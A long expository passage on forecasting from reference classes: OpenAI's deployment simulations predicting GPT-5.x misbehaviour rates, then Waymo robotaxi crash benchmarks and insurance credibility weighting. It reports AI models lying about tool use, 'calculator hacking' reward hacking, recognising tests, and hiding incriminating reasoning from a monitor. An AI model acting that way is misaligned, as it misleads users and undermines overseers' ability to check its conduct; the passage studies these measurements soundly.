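The simulation was good at predicting whether a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across three releases, there were 13 such changes in the categories that the Challenging Prompts also cover. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

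Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from the extremism prompts. No model failed any of them, so that test could not predict a rise or a fall, and it accounts for three of the six misses. Without extremism, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. Counting the ties as misses is fair, because a test that no model fails is useless for forecasting, but all three reflect the same flaw. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and the researchers already had the outcomes of the other nine.

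Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by multiplicative error, which is how many times too high or too low a forecast was. If the true rate is 20, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates.

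These are good results, but for GPT-5.4 the old rates predicted about as well as the simulation. Calculated from the published figures, the median error is about 1.5 for both methods, and the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. Both correlations are high mainly because rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts more than 100 times as often as it wrote that it was being evaluated, and any method that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation.

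The table shows nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
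| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the old rate in the top five rows and did worse in the bottom four. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the old rates on average. To test it, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true, and took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category. They then reversed the signs of those differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. The simulation did at least as well as its actual result in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the data do not support the hypothesis. The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's excellent forecast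 for lying about tools and its poor one for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

The simulation was more accurate than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because, after seeing the outcomes, they made a correction that affected it.

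### Which categories will change?

The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the 11, arguing that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

That is reasonable as a statement of priorities, but it doesn't help anyone choose a method, because nobody knows before release which categories' rates will change. If a rate hasn't changed, the old rate is bound to be a good forecast, and any error in the simulation makes the simulated forecast worse.

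A forecaster can see which categories the simulation predicts will change. By the published figures, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in four of those the old rate was closer to the actual rate. In this small sample, a large simulated rise or fall was no better than a coin toss for deciding whether to abandon the old rate.

The method can be good at predicting direction and still do so poorly here because the simulated rates have biases of their own, which partly cancel when one simulated rate is compared with another. The simulation put harassment by GPT-5.2 at 37.6 per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. It put GPT-5.4 at 36.5, which is about a third below the real rate for GPT-5.2 but almost the same as the simulated one. The comparison between simulated rates is nearer the truth, since the real rate rose slightly to 63.4.

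This suggests taking the level from the old record and the change from the simulation. For harassment, that gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, and the error falls from 1.7 to 1.2. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the correction makes the forecast worse, lowering it from a nearly perfect 12.0 to 8.0. Across the nine disallowed-content categories for which Williams and colleagues give all the figures, the correction would have reduced the geometric mean error only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

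The biases also matter to readers of the system card, where OpenAI published an early set of forecasts. One was that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected real rates to be lower than forecast because the simulation left out the product's other safeguards. In 10 of the 11 categories on the card, the rate that Williams and colleagues later observed was higher than forecast. Part of the difference may come from changes in measurement, since the card and the paper have different figures for some of GPT-5.2's rates. Their figures for GPT-5.2's harassment rate agree, however, and the forecast for GPT-5.4's harassment rate was still too low.

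### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

OpenAI's simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a fall of about 85%, and the rate instead roughly tripled. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate, though still too low by a factor of 3.2.

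Chance can't explain a miss of this size. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases. For three cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 per 100,000, far below 35.2.

That leaves two explanations. The test environment may have been unlike the real product, or users may have started to have different conversations once the new model was out. After release, the researchers could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations:

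forecast ÷ observed = (simulated on old conversations ÷ simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations ÷ observed).

The first ratio on the right reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the test environment stay the same. The second reflects the change in environment, because the model and the conversations stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

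Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Such a problem is easier to deal with than a change in users' habits, which engineers can't prevent. Still, the figure of 2.5 comes from a single release in which one chatbot replaced a similar one, and they caution that their results are not evidence about a model that can do something quite new.

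Developers can look for a faulty environment before release by running the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rate. A large gap in a category makes the forecast for that category less reliable, and the old rate may be a better forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with the next model, compares GPT-5.4's real and simulated rates. It calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges biases that are sometimes significant. One suspected cause is the software that removes personal details, which may have led the grader to flag honest replies as fabricated.

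The simulation was more useful for discovering that calculator hacking existed. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found the behaviour before that model's release, even though nobody was looking for it. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

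### One deployment, changing rates

A forecast of "GPT-5.2's rate" assumes that the model has a single rate. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's weekly rates varied a good deal. In the median category, the variation within one deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only in the categories with the largest variation.

Some of this is not due to the model. OpenAI revised its instructions to the models and made other adjustments during the same weeks, and users' interests change with the seasons and the news. Strictly speaking, each new set of instructions created a new deployment. The data are not sufficient to separate these causes.

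The age of the data is therefore another property that defines a reference class. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from a period of about seven weeks, hoping that the breadth would make the sample less sensitive to short-lived trends. They now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice. A shorter period defines a narrower class, which makes the estimate less precise. If conversations arrive at a steady rate, keeping only the last of seven weeks leaves a seventh of the data and makes the confidence interval about 2.6 times as wide.

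### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise an ordinary safety test and behave better than it would with a real user, and a larger sample of tests will not solve this problem. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens test results as evidence of how the model behaves with real users, without showing that the model behaves badly.

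Williams and colleagues studied this with GPT-5.2. They showed full transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The format usually revealed that a transcript came from a test, for example an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

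A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one on each of the three measures.

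These figures show that the model could tell tests from real use and sometimes thought about the difference. To correct a test score, a forecaster would need to know how much better the model behaved as a result, which the figures don't measure.

The Challenging Prompts gave poor forecasts because people chose prompts on which earlier models had failed, and a new model may fail on different ones. Evaluation awareness doesn't explain the poor forecasts, since these prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests of this sort don't suffer from that problem.

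### A public substitute

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their conversations be published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

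This forecast uses the right model but takes its conversations from a substitute population. The conversations are at least two years old, and the people in them had agreed to let strangers read them, which may have put off anyone with something sensitive to discuss.

Forecasts from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An error of 2.44 is small enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too large for most comparisons between successive models. In 14 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of less than 2.44.

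Outside auditors also can't see the models' full reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't release it, and the grader uses that reasoning to judge whether a model was being deceptive. When the grader didn't have it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion blog post, reports a larger version of the experiment. It adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and uses 19 categories, so its figures differ from those in the paper. The error in the misalignment categories was 3.6 with access to the reasoning and 4.0 without it. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, even though the WildChat conversations predate the model by more than a year. This supports the idea that some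 failures come from the model itself and will appear with almost any users.

Other failures depend much more on the task. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out several steps. These include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. The forecast errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6, since the same six make up most of the misalignment categories. Presumably the two figures are different kinds of average, and a few very large errors dominate the larger one. WildChat provides little evidence about agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

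A public dataset allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Agreement on order doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate, however. Only OpenAI's models had real-world rates to check against, so nobody knows whether a simulated rate for another company's model would be off by a factor of two or ten. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models when judging.

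### Businesses, developers and coding agents

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations by OpenAI employees. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff; the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models; and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

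A bank might use the API to build an assistant on GPT-5.4 for customers with questions about overdrafts, writing its own instructions, connecting the model to its own records, and choosing its own safeguards. With no published rates for such products, the consumer figures may be the narrowest statistics available to the bank. But the sample behind those figures excludes every deployment of the bank's kind. That exclusion is an undercutting defeater for applying the figures to the bank, and the data don't show whether the bank's rate will be higher or lower.

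WildChat gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Replacing recent ChatGPT conversations with older ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, even though both sets came from members of the public chatting with an assistant. The difference between consumer chat and a banking product connected to live accounts is probably greater. A bank that calculated its range by multiplying and dividing the consumer rate by only 2.44 would be too confident.

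Coding agents are even harder to simulate, because their actions have effects outside the conversation. In one task, an agent may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that couldn't tell the runs apart would be expected to pick the simulated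 one 50% of the time.

The results were less clear for a newer model. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and found seriously misaligned actions in 34 (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the judge picked the simulated run as real only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. To check whether this awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown it. Astra still had 57% fewer serious cases.

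That check covers only awareness that a model puts into words. The monitor that counted the serious cases judged them from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to Astra revealing less. OpenAI also warns that results from its own staff's coding don't directly measure safety in use outside the company.

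A business that keeps records of its own conversations can replay them with a new model before switching to it, using its own instructions and simulated versions of its own tools, instead of relying on any of these populations. Its own conversations are a much better reference class, but the sample will be small. At GPT-5.4's observed rate of harassment, 10,000 logged conversations would contain about six cases, and a 95% interval around six runs from roughly two to thirteen. For calculator hacking, the expected number is between three and four. The business could detect a failure that had become ten times as common, but it would often miss one that had become only twice as common.

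## Waymo's robotaxis in new cities and on freeways

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. When it enters a new city, its software is already in use elsewhere but the surroundings change, whereas when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2, the model changed and the conversations stayed much the same. Officials in the new city would like to know how often the taxis will crash there. Before the first ride, their best statistics are Waymo's record in other cities and the record of human drivers in their own.

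Most published figures give the percentage by which Waymo's crash rate falls below a human crash rate, known as a benchmark. The benchmark has its own reference class. Whoever calculates it must choose which drivers, roads and hours to include, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

### Making a human benchmark specific

Comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers first requires using the same unit for both. A fleet counts how many of its own vehicles crash, while official summaries often count crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle. For the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers against the first figure and better against the second.

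The city matters even more. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* compares the 50 most populous urban areas in the country. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the local drivers would, judged against that average, seem about three times safer than humans in Boston and three times more dangerous in Memphis.

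Across the same 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A benchmark that includes freeway miles would therefore make a fleet that never uses freeways look worse than it is.

Matching the type of vehicle probably makes less difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, includes lorries and motorcycles in its figures for human drivers. Its stated reason is that passenger vehicles account for over 90% of the miles people drive in urban areas.

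Crash rates also differ within a city, and taxis go where the customers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, adjusted for this. The researchers, all Waymo employees, divided three counties into cells of a little over a square kilometre, calculated the human crash rate in each, and averaged the rates according to where Waymo drives:

dynamic benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ Σ (Waymo's miles in cell).

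The adjusted benchmark is the crash rate human drivers would have if they spread their miles over the county as Waymo does. The adjustment raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, by 21% in Los Angeles and by 14% in Phoenix. In San Francisco, a fleet with two such crashes per million miles would be 66% below the human rate before the adjustment and 75% below after it.

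The benchmark is "dynamic" because it changes with where Waymo drives. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco in and around the Sunset, which has fewer crashes than the areas it entered later. At that stage, the adjustment lowered the benchmark. A fleet may therefore spend its first months in a new city on easier streets, which makes its early record weaker evidence about later years.

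Time of day is harder to match, because few places record human mileage by the hour. Chen and colleagues had such data only for San Francisco in 2016, where matching on time alone raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later used commercial traffic data for four areas. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average, and Waymo does a much larger share of its driving at night than people do. Matching on both place and time raised the benchmark by 41 to 71%, depending on the kind of crash. Against the matched benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 69 to 75%.

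Robotaxi and human driving can be matched only on conditions for which human mileage data exist. Police record whether a driver was drunk or the road was foggy, but nobody counts the miles people drive drunk or in fog.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Federal regulators have required companies to report robotaxi crashes since 2021, and until 2025 that included scrapes too minor for a motorist to report. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 such crashes without a driver, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few for the distance its cars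 drove.

The rates below are per million miles and leave out freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

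The result depends heavily on the screening, in which three people judged which incidents a motorist would bother to report. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. If they had kept only the 25 they felt sure about, it would have been 88% below. Neither would be a fair comparison.

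The mix of cities matters less. The pooled human rate weights each city by how much people drive there, so Los Angeles and Phoenix dominate it. Weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives a rate of 3.84 and reduces Waymo's advantage only from 68% to 67%.

San Francisco's 35% looks like an outlier, possibly because of the benchmark. The human figures cover the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove more or less within San Francisco. Chen and colleagues' rate for the county alone is 5.86, which would put the same 25 crashes 73% below human drivers. Their dynamic benchmark of 8.08 would put them 81% below. Those rates are an imperfect match because they come from 2022 and cover only passenger vehicles. But under the specificity rule, the county is a better comparison than the wider area, so 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage there.

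Comparing Waymo with safer human drivers, by contrast, reduces its advantage. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with these drivers, Waymo's overall advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68% to about 53%. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes, but someone deciding whether to drive home sober or take a robotaxi should use the stricter one.

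### Two crashes in Austin

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2024 had to predict Waymo's future crash rate in Austin. Waymo's rate matched human drivers' in the city's own record, but was two-thirds lower than theirs in the record pooled across cities. Austin is the more specific class, so its record is the better guide if its statistics were reliable enough to use.

Waymo's two crashes in Austin are too few to show that it did worse there than in the other three cities. With one crash fewer, its Austin rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more, 55% above it. In the other three cities, Waymo had 62 crashes in 49.4 million miles, or 1.26 per million. At that rate, we would expect 0.7 crashes in Austin, with about a 15% chance of two or more.

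The 95% confidence interval for Austin runs from about 0.44 to 13 crashes per million miles. It contains the interval for the other cities, 0.96 to 1.61, so Kyburg's rule selects the pooled figure. The Austin interval also contains the human rate, so Austin's record alone could not show whether Waymo was better or worse than the local drivers.

Two crashes are still some evidence that Waymo drove worse in Austin than elsewhere. If it drove no better than Austin's drivers, two crashes were about 2.2 times as likely as they were if it drove the way it did elsewhere. A forecaster who had given a 10% chance to Waymo being no better than Austin's drivers should have raised that to about 20%. Insurers would blend the Austin record with the pooled one, but with only half a million miles in Austin, the blend would stay close to the pooled rate.

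The favorable evidence from Austin was just as weak. None of Waymo's crashes there caused an injury, but by the 3/*n* rule, no injury crashes in 555,000 miles is compatible with a rate of up to 5.4 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 1.4 in the IIHS data.

By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven 21 million miles in Austin. Waymo reported that its rate of injury crashes there was 84% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% below across all its cities. The IIHS study used a different measure, and the software had changed since then. But a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would be very unlikely to have such a record, so the pooled figure was the better forecast.

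### Why Waymo reports a larger reduction

Waymo's figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The IIHS figure of 68% includes crashes that hurt nobody. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction for injury crashes alone.

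The two sources differ more than those numbers show. IIHS reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, whereas Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77, both about 2.5 times as high. For its own cars, Waymo counts every alleged injury, including some that the IIHS researchers screened out, such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. For human drivers, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, counts only the counties it serves, and weights them by where it drives. These differences nearly cancel in the overall reduction but not in San Francisco, where the reduction is 76% in the IIHS data and 90% in Waymo's.

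The correction for unreported crashes is the hardest of these to check because it applies one national estimate to every city. Without the correction, Waymo's figure would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo's cars also injure fewer people because many are empty. Nearly half of those in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Of those serious enough to compare with police data, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The public benefits when an empty car crashes instead of an occupied one, but this doesn't protect passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

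### Predicting the next city

A forecaster can use Waymo's record to predict its crash rate in a new city by assuming either that the cars will crash as often per mile as they do elsewhere or that their crash rate will be lower than local drivers' by the same percentage as elsewhere.

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of both. Each row of the table gives a prediction of one city's rate of injury crashes per million miles, based on the other four cities, as if that city were new.

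| City | Human benchmark | Predicted from Waymo's rate | Predicted from Waymo's reduction | Waymo's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.81 |

Waymo's own rate predicted better than the percentage reduction in every city except Austin. It was off by at most a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.7 for the percentage reduction. The human benchmark varies more than threefold between these cities, while Waymo's rate varies by a factor of 1.7 and doesn't follow the benchmark closely. Some of the human variation may come from record-keeping, since Waymo acknowledges that people report injuries more often in some places than in others, while its own reports follow one federal rule. The percentage reduction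 is the right number for deciding whether robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace, but it is a poor predictor of how many crashes will happen in a city.

An error of at most 1.4 compares well with the forecasts for GPT-5.4, but this test was easy because all five cities contributed miles from overlapping periods and Waymo had chosen them. None of the cities gets much snow, so the table offers little guidance for a city with snowy winters, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. Waymo's software also changes. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that it may now differ from the software that drove many of those miles. Waymo combines data from different releases because separating them would leave too few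 crashes in each group.

### Closed lanes

Driving on freeways was a bigger change for Waymo than expanding to a new city. The company began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025, and a year later it offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The first trouble came in May 2026, when robotaxis drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide and recalled the cars in June. The recall report described more than a dozen such entries, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

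On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else but continued driverless service on surface streets.

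The fault probably also affected Waymo's vehicles outside the state, where the DMV has no authority. On 20 November Waymo announced two further recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### What the crash record leaves out

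Waymo answered the ban partly by pointing to its 82% and 95%. Two undercutting defeaters stand between those figures and the freeway.

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few miles on them, and its best results come from situations that freeways are built to avoid. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Together with crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, these make up nearly two-thirds of all the injury crashes it avoided. Without these categories, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 67%, so the overall figure depends partly on driving on ordinary streets. The 67% isn't a forecast for freeways, because higher speeds change both the driving and the injuries.

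Only freeway miles can supply the missing evidence. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles. A fleet would need to drive about 4.3 million freeway miles there without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

The prediction can also fail because the chosen outcome, crashes, leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, so its crash rate falls very slightly. Waymo's cars could do this every night and keep an excellent record until one of them hit a worker.

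The company told reporters that the incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The first point is true but is not very reassuring. If cars entered work zones 20 times without hitting anything, the chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The DMV based its argument on specific incidents rather than a crash rate. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the hazard lay in "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. He added that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed those in May. A few incidents are too small a sample to establish how often the cars fail, but the DMV's argument is sound because a single incident after the fix is enough to show that it hadn't worked.

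If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on freeways too, the ban adds some risk with every trip that goes back to a human driver. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate that risk, because the company has published no freeway crash rate to compare with that of human drivers. Barring the cars only from construction zones would have sent fewer trips back to human drivers, but it would have relied on the cars to respond to closures, which they had failed to do.

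The freeways will stay off limits until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Miles driven are the wrong measure of exposure here, because most miles contain no closure. The useful denominator is the number of closures the cars encounter, counting only separate tests. Three cars that run the same software and meet the same closure on the same night provide little more evidence than one car would.

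## Pricing insurance for a driverless fleet with a short record

An insurer that covers a robotaxi fleet in a new city has to set a premium before the fleet has driven far enough there to show how often it crashes. The local record is specific but short, while the record of the wider class is long but may not fit. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, don't choose between the two. They take a weighted average:

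estimate = Z × the deployment's own rate + (1 − Z) × the class rate.

Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the fleet's own record. It is 0 for a fleet that has driven no miles and approaches 1 as the fleet drives more.

### Where the weight comes from

Suppose the true crash rates of the deployments in a class have variance *a*. If an insurer uses the class average to estimate one deployment's true rate, the expected squared error is *a*.

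The deployment's own record provides a second guess. It is right on average, but luck pushes it up or down, and its expected squared error is *v*/*n*. Here *n* is the distance driven and *v* is the variance due to chance over one unit of distance. The two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error of the blend is

Z² × *v*/*n* + (1 − Z)² × *a*.

Raising Z increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when Z × *v*/*n* = (1 − Z) × *a*, and solving for Z gives

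Z = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* = *v*/*a*.

*k* is the ratio of chance variation within a deployment to real variation between deployments. It is measured in miles, and the record of a fleet that has driven *k* miles gets a weight of one half. The Swiss actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published the standard version of this formula in 1970.

In an invented example, a class of robotaxi fleets has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, and *k* is 8 million miles. A new fleet has 4 such crashes in its first 2 million miles, a rate of 2.0. The fleet's own rate gets a weight of 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2 and the class rate gets the remaining 0.8, so the estimate is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04 crashes per million miles. This is 30% above the class rate, although the fleet's own rate is two and a half times the class rate. An insurer would get the same estimate by adding 8 million imaginary miles at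 the class rate to the fleet's record, which makes 10.4 crashes in 10 million miles.

The table shows the estimate if the fleet goes on having 2.0 injury crashes per million miles.

| Miles driven locally | *k* = 2 million | *k* = 8 million | *k* = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.40 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 8 million | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| 32 million | 1.93 | 1.76 | 1.27 |

With *k* at 8 million, if the first four crashes were bad luck and the fleet then crashes at the class rate, the estimate falls to 0.95 after 8 million miles and 0.86 after 32 million.

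When crashes happen independently of one another, *v* equals the average rate. A *k* of 8 million then means that the true rates of fleets typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.3. With a *k* of 2 million, they typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.6, so the class average is a weaker guide to any one fleet's rate. With a *k* of 50 million, the fleets are nearly alike, and an insurer should attribute most of a bad start to luck.

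### Blending and choosing

Kyburg's rule, which selects a single class, is as sensitive to one extra event here as it was for the clinic's chatbot. If the class rate comes from 100 million miles, the rule uses only that rate and predicts 0.8, despite the fleet's 4 crashes. After a fifth crash, it would use only the fleet's record and predict 2.5, while the credibility estimate would rise only from 1.04 to 1.14.

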